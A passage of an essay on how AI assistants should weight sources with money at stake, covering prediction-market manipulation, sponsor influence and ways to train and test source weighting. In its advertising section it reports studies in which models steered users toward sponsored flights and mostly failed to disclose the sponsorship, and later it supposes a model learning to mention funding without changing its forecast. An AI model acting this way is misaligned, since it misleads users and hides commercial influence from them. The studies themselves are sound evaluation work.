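An author might not need to bet at all to appear to have money at stake. TechSpot's *Polymarket paid influencers to fake winning bets* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Polymarket paid at least 10 influencers to post videos of fake wins, using dummy websites. CBS News' *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets* reports that the New York City Council said in August 2026 it was investigating the advertising of Polymarket, Kalshi and two other companies. The videos promoted betting rather than anyone's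 forecasts, but they show how easy it is to pretend to have money at stake.

Polymarket records every trade publicly, so an assistant could check a bet if the author identified her account. But it couldn't see whether she had hedged the bet elsewhere. It should give a displayed bet little weight unless it can rule out a hedge and has some idea of what she gains from being believed.

### Changing the outcome

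A trader who holds a contract until it settles has a stake in accuracy only if she can't influence the outcome. Dai and colleagues studied a Polymarket contract that paid a dollar if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. Prices then partly reversed, which suggests that traders were pushing the price rather than reacting to news.

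The researchers found that in normal windows, a side whose price implied at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. In the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, such a side lost 34% of the time when the late push went against it. Someone who quoted that price as a probability would have been badly wrong, and the traders who distorted it had plenty of money at stake.

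Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in these windows over two months. They chose the accounts by profit, so some owners may just have been lucky. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon calculated over the last 60 seconds. A group of 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. We would expect accounts chosen for their past profits to do worse later anyway, but the bursts of late trading also largely disappeared.

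Few people will ask an assistant what Bitcoin's price will be in five minutes, but the same problem could affect a contract on whether a mayor will say "evacuation" in a speech, since one member of her staff could determine the outcome. Nobody can control a hurricane, but a contract on its wind speed still depends on someone's measurement, and the rules have to specify whose measurement counts.

### When models and markets rely on each other

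Kalshi now uses data from The Weather Company to settle some of its weather contracts. In return, The Weather Company shows Kalshi's odds in The Weather Channel app and on weather.com, according to *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026). An assistant that finds the same odds on Kalshi and weather.com has found only one source. If the company's forecast also agrees with the odds, that may add little evidence, because traders can read the forecast before they trade.

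Language models can create similar loops. CJR's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) describes a study of AI-written news timelines in 152 Polymarket markets, each with at least $1 million at stake. The Associated Press confirmed that 353 links in the timelines did not lead to authentic AP stories. One entry announced a presidential run by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that never happened. Another credited the Financial Times with reporting a deal between the United States and Iran, but linked to a pro-Russian website. The newspaper had reported only that the two countries were "edging closer" to a deal.

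A notice on the page says that the timelines play no role in how a market resolves. That protects the settlement, but traders can still act on a false entry, and an assistant that reads the page can repeat it. The newspaper's name could make the assistant more likely to trust the entry, since models tend to favor newspapers over individuals. The study doesn't show whether any of these entries moved a price. Kalshi, which agreed to put Grok inside its exchange, could face the same problem.

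When an assistant and a market rely on each other, a mistake can become larger and harder to notice. Suppose an assistant's answer is the average of its own estimate and the market price, and traders set the price halfway between their own information and the assistant's answer. A false story raises the assistant's own estimate by six points, while the traders' information is correct. If the traders ignored the assistant, its answer would be three points too high. Because they use its answer, it ends up four points too high and the price two points too high, so the market appears to support the mistake.

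### The maker's own interests

The developer that decides how an assistant weights its sources may also have a conflict of interest. It might, for example, have a data deal with an exchange or sell products that its assistant discusses. A user who sees Kalshi's odds in ChatGPT can't tell to what extent money influenced the choice of exchange. A developer could sincerely argue that prices are trustworthy because traders have money at stake, and still have chosen one exchange over another for commercial reasons.

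Advertising creates another conflict. ChatGPT shows labeled advertisements below its answers, and Google may show advertisements above, below or, in some countries, within its AI Overviews, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). If a shutter company pays for each click on an advertisement below the homeowner's answer, the developer may earn more when the answer frightens her. A label on the advertisement doesn't tell her whether the advertising affected the answer.

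Models often favor a sponsor when their instructions encourage it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 models to help users book flights. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the models prioritize certain airlines. Given a choice between a sponsored flight and a similar one at roughly half the price, 18 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to wealthier users and 49% to poorer users.

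Models that favored sponsors less didn't necessarily disclose sponsorship more often. In a test where the user had already chosen another airline, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the cases where it brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 in 89%.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with 12 models and broadly confirmed the results. They also found that such measurements can be fragile. Their first attempt put the rate of nondisclosure at 3%, because the model that graded the answers had access to hidden reasoning that mentioned the sponsors. After they fixed this and other problems, the rate averaged 72% across ten open models.

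These experiments show what models do when a company instructs them to favor a sponsor, but not whether any company gives its public assistant such instructions, or whether a model would distort a hurricane probability as readily as it recommends a sponsor's flight. The instructions were only a few sentences in a prompt that users normally can't see, so outsiders would find it hard to rule out similar ones in a public assistant.

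### What assistants and their makers can do

Comparing different kinds of sources makes manipulation harder. The shutter company can buy hurricane contracts, but that won't change the weather agency's estimate. Rasooly and Rozzi found that prices recovered 47% of the way within a week when the same question also appeared on Metaculus, and 23% when it didn't. Only about 9% of their markets were on both sites, so the difference could be due to chance.

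An assistant can also average a price over time. A 44-point plunge that lasts ten minutes changes a 24-hour average by only 0.3 points. But averaging does little to reduce the effect of a small push that lasts for weeks, and it delays the response to real news. If a storm forms and the price jumps from 20 to 50 cents, a seven-day average will still be about 24 cents a day later. The assistant should therefore use the latest price when news explains the change, and an average otherwise.

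Ibrahim and Zaki recommend that journalists who quote odds also report details like the contract's wording and trading volume, and say whether trading was unusually one-sided. Assistants could do the same and disclose any commercial tie between the exchange and the developer. Since models so often left out sponsorships, the software that displays the answer should add this disclosure automatically. Users can also partly protect themselves. When Maier and colleagues had users first ask for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open models.

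Too much suspicion is also harmful. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers who merely suspected manipulation relied too little on market prices and made worse decisions, even when nobody was manipulating the prices. An assistant that ignored every price someone might have manipulated would make the same mistake.

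The fourth premise is false for stakes that authors can easily display or secretly hedge, because authors would soon produce more of them if assistants rewarded them. It is more plausible for a heavily traded contract on an event that nobody can influence, since distorting its price by much is expensive and the distortion is usually brief. The strong form of the proposal is much more vulnerable to manipulation than the weak form, because an author who fakes a stake can go straight to the top of its ranking. Under the weak form, a developer can limit how far any one stake moves the answer, and lower that limit if sources of that kind become less accurate.

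## Training a model to weight sources well

A developer can try to limit how much an author's stake affects a model's answers by writing a rule into the model's instructions, scoring each type of source, training the model on labeled examples, or rewarding accurate answers so that the model learns which sources help. These methods are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

### Written instructions

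The developer can instruct the model, in a few sentences, to check who pays each author and for what before it gives a probability. Writing this rule takes an afternoon, and anyone can read it. In the YouTube sponsorship test, a similar instruction helped only a little.

Prompts meant to improve forecasts have helped even less. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) used an automated search for better prompts, but the prompts it found barely affected the model's performance. Xu et al. (2026) also conclude in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that the prompt changes researchers have tested often fail to improve accuracy.

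Models may not act on what they are told about a source. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test in which two open models, Gemma and Qwen, answered multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt gave a predictor's answer and stated how often the predictor was right. If it is right with probability r and its mistakes are spread evenly, the likelihood ratio for its answer over any other option is

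3r / (1 − r)

A stated reliability of 25% gives a ratio of 1, so the models should have ignored the predictor. At 0%, they should have ruled out its answer. Instead, both models moved substantially toward its answer in both cases, and they moved further at 1% than at 5%.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites earlier work that distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but failing to use that judgment. Asking who pays the source may help with the first problem but not the second.

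### Fixed scores for types of source

A developer can also have software apply the weights before the model reads anything. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on 120 health documents, ten of which were deliberately misleading. Search tools commonly rank documents by how similar their text is to the question. The researchers multiplied that similarity by a score for the type of source:

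| Type of source | Score |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organization's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| Post by a user | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

For each of ten questions, the software found the 15 most similar documents, multiplied their similarities by these scores and kept the top five. Across all ten questions, relevant documents filled 36 of the 50 places (72%), up from 24 (48%).

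This test was too small to settle much. The researchers set the scores by hand and didn't test whether the improvement was statistically significant. They counted a document as relevant if it matched the topic, so the higher share of relevant documents doesn't mean the documents were more accurate. They also didn't check whether a model gave better answers after reading them.

The effect on misleading documents, which is closer to what an assistant needs, was tiny. They took 14 of the 50 places instead of 16. Their number fell for four questions, rose for two and stayed the same for four. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least four of the six changes would be falls 34% of the time.

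Even this was an easy test, because the misleading documents carried accurate labels such as "AI-generated". When the researchers gave them more respectable labels, the scores were less effective at keeping them out. The table also makes concealment slightly advantageous, since an AI-generated page would score higher if its origin were unknown.

The scores also rate sources by the type of institution behind them rather than by what the author stands to gain or lose. An insurer's record of paid claims and its lobbying paper would both count as an organization's report. Suppose a Tampa blog post about the failed inspections at the pumping station has a similarity of 0.90 to the homeowner's question, and a general government leaflet on hurricanes has a similarity of 0.55. The post scores 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 and the leaflet scores 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495, so the leaflet comes first. *Whom to Trust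 About the Unseen* notes that credibility depends on the claim, which is a basic problem for any scheme that gives a source one rating for everything.

### Labeled examples

Training can teach a model to use notes about credibility. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) reported that ChatGPT was not very sensitive to such notes when they appeared only in its prompt. The researchers therefore converted existing question-and-answer collections into about 15,000 training examples. Each document in these examples was labeled as having high, medium or low credibility, and the explanations took the labels into account.

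But those labels came from software that measured how well each document matched the question, so a lobbyist's report can score highly. The training could teach a model to follow labels, but someone still had to supply good ones. *CrEst* (2025) addressed this by estimating documents' credibility without human labels. It then either gives the model the estimates in the prompt or uses them to adjust the model's attention to each document.

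In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained models to write the notes themselves. Before answering, the model labels whether each document supports an answer, rates the quality of the document's source and identifies the kind of disagreement among the documents. It then answers with citations, or refuses if it judges the evidence insufficient. The researchers used only 943 examples for training and validation, and tested four models on another 736.

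Refusals were scored with F1, which is 1 if a model refuses exactly when it should. Untrained models scored at most 0.429, even with 1,965 words of instructions. Trained models scored at least 0.826, and cutting their instructions to 40 words made no measurable difference. Models trained only on the final answers did worse on every measure with the 40-word instructions, so practice in judging the documents seems to have helped.

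This is good evidence that examples can work where long instructions fail. It is weaker evidence about motives, because the researchers measured refusals, citations and handling of disagreement, not how much a biased source changed a probability estimate. The source-quality ratings in the examples came from web addresses, and a panel of language models did the labeling. A model trained this way could learn the panel's prejudices. If every columnist in the examples has a low rating, it may learn to dismiss the Tampa columnist even when she has the inspection records.

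A developer could reduce this risk by writing pairs of examples that differ in one fact. In one version, a short seller keeps his position until a court rules on his accusation, and in the other he closes it the afternoon he makes the accusation. The model then can't get both right by learning one rule for all short sellers.

### Learning reliability from the text itself

A model might also learn which sources to trust without labels, based on how well each source's statements fit the rest of the training text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with small models.

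The researchers replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and used two random strings of letters as "sources" for statements about who the aliases were. In the first stage of training, one source's statements were correct. For example, one might identify "xyz" as Cleopatra, while a separate training example described xyz as a queen. The other source's statements were false, such as one identifying "abc" as Socrates when other examples placed abc in modern Britain. In the second stage, both sources identified new aliases, and the training text contained nothing else about those aliases. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers relied more on the first source's statements, although nothing in the second stage showed that this source was more reliable.

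The main experiments used a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the effect was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size. The model treated the two sources alike when the first was right only half the time. When the first was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed its false statements more than the other source's true ones, so learning to trust a source can lead a model to accept that source's errors.

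When the researchers asked directly who an alias was, the model unexpectedly did better with a source it had never seen than with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this, and had no conclusive explanation for the main effect either. They also warned that widespread conspiracy theories could make an unreliable source look reliable, because many other pages would agree with it.

Later work gives little reason to rely on this method. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on documents that asserted false facts. Replacing the fictional people and institutions in the documents with well-known ones, or removing them, had no strong effect on what the models came to believe. Replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat weakened the beliefs.

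That would make sense if models judge sources largely by style. *The SMeL Test* (2025) argues that they have to, because developers usually train them on text without information about where it came from. It suggests that adding details such as web addresses to the training text could help. An address would let a model connect an insurer's pages with one another, but it wouldn't show which of those pages the insurer uses to set prices.

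### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The model forecasts the same event several times, perhaps reading different pages or weighting them differently, and each forecast gets a reward based on a proper scoring rule. Training then makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely. If a major hurricane hits Florida, an attempt that relied on the insurer's 30% loses 0.49 under the Brier score, and one that relied on the agency's 20% loses 0.64. The insurer's figure may have done better by luck, but over thousands of questions the model should learn to rely on whichever sources improve its forecasts.

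In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training improved the Brier score of a model this size from 0.214 to 0.197, about level with OpenAI's o1.

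Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training a larger open model on about 10,000 questions. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of the best general models in the comparison, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Mantic had collected the research for each question beforehand, so the model could learn to use sources but not to find them. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that also trains the model to choose its searches.

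Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, did both and then measured where the improvement came from. They trained a model on 1,028 events, with several forecast dates for most of them. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on new events. (They added the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so these scores run higher than the others here.) They then exchanged the articles that the original and trained models had found:

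- Four models, including two from other companies, forecast better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016.
- Given the same articles, the trained model beat the original by 0.058 to 0.060.
- Given no articles, it still beat the original by 0.035.

Much of the improvement therefore had nothing to do with sources. Subtracting the 0.035 leaves about 0.025 for better use of the articles, and perhaps only part of that came from weighting their authors correctly. The trained model was also still less accurate than the crowd, which on average gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times the probability the model did.

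The details of the reward can undo its honesty. A common training method divides each reward by how much rewards vary among the attempts at that question. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% and the attempts cluster around 70%. Their Brier scores vary 70/30 times as much when it stays dry as when it rains, so the division shrinks the lesson from dry days. By Ye and colleagues' formula, the training then aims for odds of

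(70/30) × (70/30) ≈ 5.4

or about 84%. They found that removing the division improved the probabilities and left the share of correct top choices about the same.

The quality of the training questions also matters. *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on questions a model had generated from news made forecasts worse until the researchers selected the questions carefully. An earlier account of the same dataset, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), found that a Brier reward gave models little reason to look for the answer to a hard question, because it barely penalizes a wrong guess made with low confidence. Adding a bonus for correct answers helped.

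### Market prices as part of the reward

A single outcome is a noisy training signal. A model that correctly gives an event a 20% chance will look wrong one time in five. Levy measured the effect of this noise with school math problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. He treated each answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with a yes or no drawn at random with that chance. A small model trained on 512 of these random outcomes gave the original answer about 65% of the time, compared with 75% when it trained on the answers themselves. When trained only to use the right format, it gave the original answer about 67.5% of the time, slightly more often than when it trained on the random outcomes.

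He then rewarded small models for matching the prices of the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket. Their estimates were closer to the prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. Levy also graded them against prices, so this shows that they learned to imitate the market, not that they could predict events. In a separate experiment that used real outcomes, his models gave every question a 50% probability. He added in October 2026 that he hadn't known about the problem with dividing rewards, which weakens that comparison.

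The price reward also didn't teach the models to doubt a bad source. One summary wrongly suggested that a strike had already settled a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, and a trained model answered 100% when the market price was below 1%.

Lee and colleagues propose using prices as the reward for events with few close parallels and outcomes for events with many. Xu and colleagues say that the two kinds of reward "trade variance for bias". Suppose the true chance for each question in a similar group is 20%, and the prices are all four points too high. Each price then has a squared error of 0.0016, while a single outcome has an average squared error of 0.16. Averaging N independent outcomes reduces that error to 0.16/N, so the average outcome is expected to be more accurate than the price when there are more than 100 questions.

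A developer can also combine them. If the squared gap from the price has weight w in the reward and the squared gap from the outcome has weight 1 − w, a model that believes p and faces a price m does best by reporting

(1 − w)p + wm

With w = 1, the model should report the price whatever it believes. Le's estimate for Kalshi's political contracts implied that a price of 70 cents could mean a probability of 83%. A model that worked this out would lose reward for reporting 83%, and with w = 0.5 it would report 76.5%. A model trained only on prices might still beat some individual prices, because it would learn the usual price of similar questions and ignore random errors. It would also copy any error that those prices share, so it would struggle to beat the market as a whole.

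Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using prices alongside outcomes, and giving the prices less weight when a market has few participants. This is also a sensible protection against manipulation, since a false price in the training data could affect answers long after the market has corrected it.

### Stating the rule or rewarding accuracy

A developer who states the incentive rule explicitly can inspect it, correct it and apply it to questions that have no outcome to check. But she has to choose the weights, and a crude rule dismisses whole groups of sources. A rule against trusting people who profit from optimism would have discarded the AI company leaders' useful forecasts. Favoring sources with something at stake could also give less weight to the weather agency's salaried scientists.

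Rewarding accuracy lets the model find such exceptions, but it also makes the policy harder to inspect, and the model may learn a shortcut. Many training questions come from prediction markets, so pages that mention bets may often quote a market price that is a good forecast. A model could learn to give extra weight to any text that mentions money, and the columnist could then exploit this by writing that "millions are riding on this storm". Adding training examples in which the money is irrelevant, hedged or invented would make this shortcut less rewarding.

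One compromise is to score the model's reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a system in which a second model grades each segment of the forecasting model's work against a rubric. A developer could add a rubric item for checking who paid for a claim. But the forecasting model might learn to write a sentence about funding without changing the probability it gives.

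Accuracy rewards are weakest on questions that resolve late or never. The same system trained partly on questions written to resolve three to seven days after the forecast. A model that learned from such short-term questions could trust brokerage analysts' five-year forecasts as much as their quarterly ones. When a question has no clear resolution, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education, Lee and colleagues suggest using the model's own later predictions as training targets. But if those predictions rely on the same biased sources, the training will reinforce the bias.

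The most promising approach is to reward accuracy wherever outcomes exist and give the model reliable notes on who funds each source, without specifying how much weight the notes should get. The developer can then measure how much weight the model gives them and whether it changes with the time until the outcome. Rewarding accuracy can't settle a question like whether Tampa should build the seawall, so the developer still needs written instructions. These should require the model to disclose that a writer owns land behind the wall and to assess the writer's argument anyway.

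## Testing whether a model weights sources correctly

A developer who gives a model notes on who funds each source also needs to check that the notes change its answers by the right amount. The correct weight for a statement depends on the record of comparable sources. If that record gives a likelihood ratio of 3, the statement should triple the model's odds that the statement is true.

Comparable sources match on all the other information the model has about them. If the prompt already identifies the author as a meteorologist with a good 15-year history, the record should come from other meteorologists with good histories.

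### The paired test

A paired test changes only the description of the author's incentives:

1. Give the model a question and some evidence, and ask for a probability.
2. In a new conversation, add a statement from an author whom the prompt describes as paid for accuracy, and ask again.
3. Repeat this with exactly the same statement, but describe the author as a commentator.
4. Repeat it with an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as the author's home town.
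5. Run each version several times, convert the answers to odds, and compare how far each version moved them.

The test includes the irrelevant detail because extra text can change a model's answers regardless of its content. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), adding irrelevant material reduced the effect of report order on one model's choices from 41.8 percentage points to 16.0.

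Suppose the model starts at 50%, which is odds of 1. The statement moves it to 75% (odds of 3) when the author is labeled as paid for accuracy, and to 60% (odds of 1.5) when she is labeled as a commentator. The label therefore changes the resulting odds by a factor of 2. If past data support likelihood ratios of 3 for authors paid for accuracy and 2.5 for commentators, the justified factor is only 3/2.5, or 1.2, and the model overweights the label.

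The record also shows that the model treats the author paid for accuracy correctly but makes a mistake with the commentator, whose statement should have moved it to 71% instead of 60%. A developer who knew only that the factor was too large might have mistakenly lowered the model's trust in the author paid for accuracy.

A researcher needs a large record to show that a model's weighting is wrong. Suppose authors paid for accuracy assert 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, while commentators assert 50% and 20%. If the researcher has checked 100 true and 100 false claims for each kind of author, the 95% confidence interval for the justified factor runs from about 0.65 to 2.2, so the model's factor of 2 could be right. With 1,000 of each, the interval narrows to between 0.99 and 1.45, which excludes 2.

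The correct weight is known in a few cases. For example, favorable journal articles about the older antidepressants have a likelihood ratio of 3.2. A test based on that ratio should use invented drug names so that the model can't recall the real trials.

### What researchers have swapped so far

Zhang and his colleagues' main experiment is the closest to this design, although it swapped track records instead of incentives. In 500 invented scenarios, two sources contradicted each other. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers exchanged the two records, left everything else alone, and measured how much this changed the choices of 13 models. In separate requests, they asked which source had the better record. These are some of the results for the 300 most closely matched scenarios:

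| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

A model can identify which source is more reliable and still not use that information in its answer. If the better source has been right seven times in eight, that record is a fair guide, and there are only two possible answers, then its answer has an 88% chance of being right, and a model that must choose should always choose it. But the choice doesn't show how much weight the model gave the source, because a model that moves from 49% to 51% changes its choice just as one that moves from 1% to 99% does. A paired test therefore has to ask for probabilities. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn against treating sensitivity as correctness.

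They also restated the facts about each source in an organized list and added a written rule for weighing evidence. Together, these changes raised the effect of the swap to about 65 points in two 27-billion-parameter models that had barely responded before, but did almost nothing for a smaller one. This is a better result for written instructions than in the forecasting studies, but it doesn't show that 65 points is the right amount.

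Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, varied conflicts of interest. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates, for example of how many customers a company keeps. Some versions hinted that a source had a conflict of interest, for example that an analyst had brought in the deal he was assessing. The researchers scored reliance on the analyst from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following him). The hint changed the score by 0.018 on average, and by 0.056 when no other source agreed with him. Describing a plausible method and statistics changed the score by 0.445 when no other source agreed with him.

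The models clearly responded more to how an analysis looked than to who might gain from it. But this was a weak test of incentives, because every disclosed interest favored the claim being made. Some of the public health "disclosures" were also closer to praise, such as the statement that the analyst's model had detected an earlier surge before the state did. An average effect near zero could therefore hide lower trust after real conflicts of interest and higher trust after praise.

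In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models a question with a numerical answer, told them that a real, named news site gave a certain figure, and asked again. When two sites made the same claim, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time. The size of the change correlated at 0.07 with a site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability.

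Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned true and false figures regardless of the site, so trusting better sites couldn't have made a model more accurate in this test. The results show that models break a sensible rule, but not how far their weights are from the correct ones. The reliability ratings also don't directly measure what each site's authors gain or lose.

### Cases the test set needs

A model that distrusted everyone would get the highest score on a test set that contained only misleading authors. Pradhan and Goley saw something similar when they told models to check each source's statistics. The models that became less trusting of impossible statistics also became less trusting of valid ones. Each test case therefore needs a counterpart for which the correct response is either different or the same.

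| Case | What differs between the versions | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Statement against interest | The house seller calls the roof unsafe instead of safe | Move further for "unsafe" |
| Informed author with a conflict | An AI company's leader or an uninformed outsider makes a forecast | Correct the leader's forecast by the measured bias, but keep using it |
| Thin market | Traders have put $800 or $8 million into a 24-cent contract | Rely on the price much less with $800 |
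| Sham stake | The columnist has bet $10, or has secretly hedged a large bet, or has bet nothing | Respond almost identically |
| Mirrored interests | An oil company or a solar company funds the same kind of report | Respond equally, unless their records differ |
| Repeated copies | Four sites reprint one report, or four teams investigate separately | Count the reprints once |

For the hedged bet, the prompt has to reveal the hedge, since the model can't be expected to guess it.

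Tests that swap a source's political party work best with invented parties, because real parties may have different records. For example, the economists' growth forecasts differed by party under Republican presidents but not under Democratic ones. A model that treated the two groups identically in every year would look fair but would ignore that evidence.

The test should include some copied reports whose origin the prompt states and some whose origin the model has to work out. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition alone could reverse a model's preference between sources. But when Zhang and colleagues stated where each report came from, one Qwen model's choices changed by only 6 points when a second speaker passed on the same evidence. They changed by a further 59 points when that speaker had separate evidence.

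### Scoring answers against outcomes

An outcome test compares a model's Brier scores on resolved questions with and without information about incentives. Unlike the paired test, it does not require a measured record for each kind of author. The researcher gives the model the same documents about each question in four versions: with no information about the authors, with their track records, with their incentives, and with both.

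The most important comparison is between the version with both incentives and track records and the version with track records alone, because information about incentives could be better than no information and still add nothing once track records are included.

The test needs many questions. In the worked example, moving the answer from 60% to the correct 71% improves the expected Brier score by 0.013. Even if every question contained this mistake, the researcher would need about 500 questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the mistake were half as large, she would need about 2,000. Questions that depend on the same event, like those about the battleground states in 2024, provide less evidence than independent ones.

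Published comparisons show the same difficulty. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared pairs of models on up to about 1,500 Polymarket questions. A gap of 0.009 in Brier score was statistically significant, but gaps of 0.004 were not. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, cites a calculation that a noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time in a 50-question tournament.

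The researcher should also score a forecaster who gives every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions that resolved "yes". In Li and colleagues' test this forecaster scored 0.216, while four Claude models without search scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Comparing the models only with a forecaster who always says 50%, which scores 0.25, would make their advantage look larger than it is. Where a market price exists, the researcher should include it in the comparison too.

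### Leaks and biased graders

The outcome test should use questions that resolve after the model's training data ends. A model that has already learned the answer can give it without using the sources in all four versions, so incentives would look useless even if they weren't. Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't solve this, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify which information is too recent.

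The choice of questions can also reveal answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Newspapers then write less about the company, so people who later generate questions from news reports will write fewer questions about it than forecasters would have faced at the time.

Search results are harder to control. Alur and colleagues built an automated checker to catch results that revealed later events. In a hand-checked sample of 502, it caught 16 of 25 leaks. They also blocked the largest prediction markets' websites, but news articles quote market prices, and weather.com shows Kalshi's odds. If the model finds the market price in all four versions, it may give nearly the same answer each time.

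A safer method is to save the documents when each question opens, as Lu did with news for 130 questions. This also ensures that the model reads the same material in every version.

A short program can score the probabilities in the outcome test. Tests of written explanations often use a language model as the grader, and it may share the tested model's biases, such as favoring government sources. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade several models, including itself. Its grades matched human judgments on 89 of 100 examples. With the standard prompt, Gemini's reasoning mode ranked first, but its lead over GPT-4o was only 1.1 percentage points, too small to trust from such a grader. People should check a sample of the grades without knowing which model wrote each answer.

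### What existing benchmarks leave out

A benchmark by Cattan and his colleagues contains 458 questions with real search results. Annotators labeled why the sources disagreed, for example because some were out of date, and the grader checked whether the model handled that kind of disagreement appropriately. When opinions or research findings conflicted, the model was supposed to summarize the sides neutrally. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning mode did so 36% of the time, and 73% of the time when it first classified the disagreement.

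Neutrality is a reasonable standard for questions about values. But if a manufacturer's study contradicts an independent one and the record favors independent studies, a model could lose marks for correctly saying so. The benchmark also has only five cases of misinformation, so it can't show much about deceptive sources.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an answer acknowledges disagreement. For each claim in the answer, one of its two scores divides the number of documents that contradict the claim by the number that either support or contradict it. A lower score is better. The formula doesn't account for who wrote a document or why. If the homeowner's assistant repeats the weather agency's 20%, and four websites have reprinted the columnist's prediction of certain disaster, the claim scores 4/5, or 0.8. It would score 0.5 if the reprints were counted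 as one document.

Forecasting benchmarks, by contrast, check answers against outcomes but usually don't vary the information they give a model about its sources. Li and his colleagues supplied no documents, and Lu gave each model the same short news summaries.

Researchers have carried out several parts of this design separately: swapping track records, disclosing conflicts of interest, tracing repeated reports to their origin, and scoring forecasts on resolved questions. No published study appears to have changed only an author's stake in accuracy and compared the model's response with a measured likelihood ratio, or tested whether information about authors' incentives improves forecasts once the model has their track records. The prompts would be quick to write, but compiling the records would take much longer because someone has to find out what each kind of author claimed, including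 the claims that turned out to be false.
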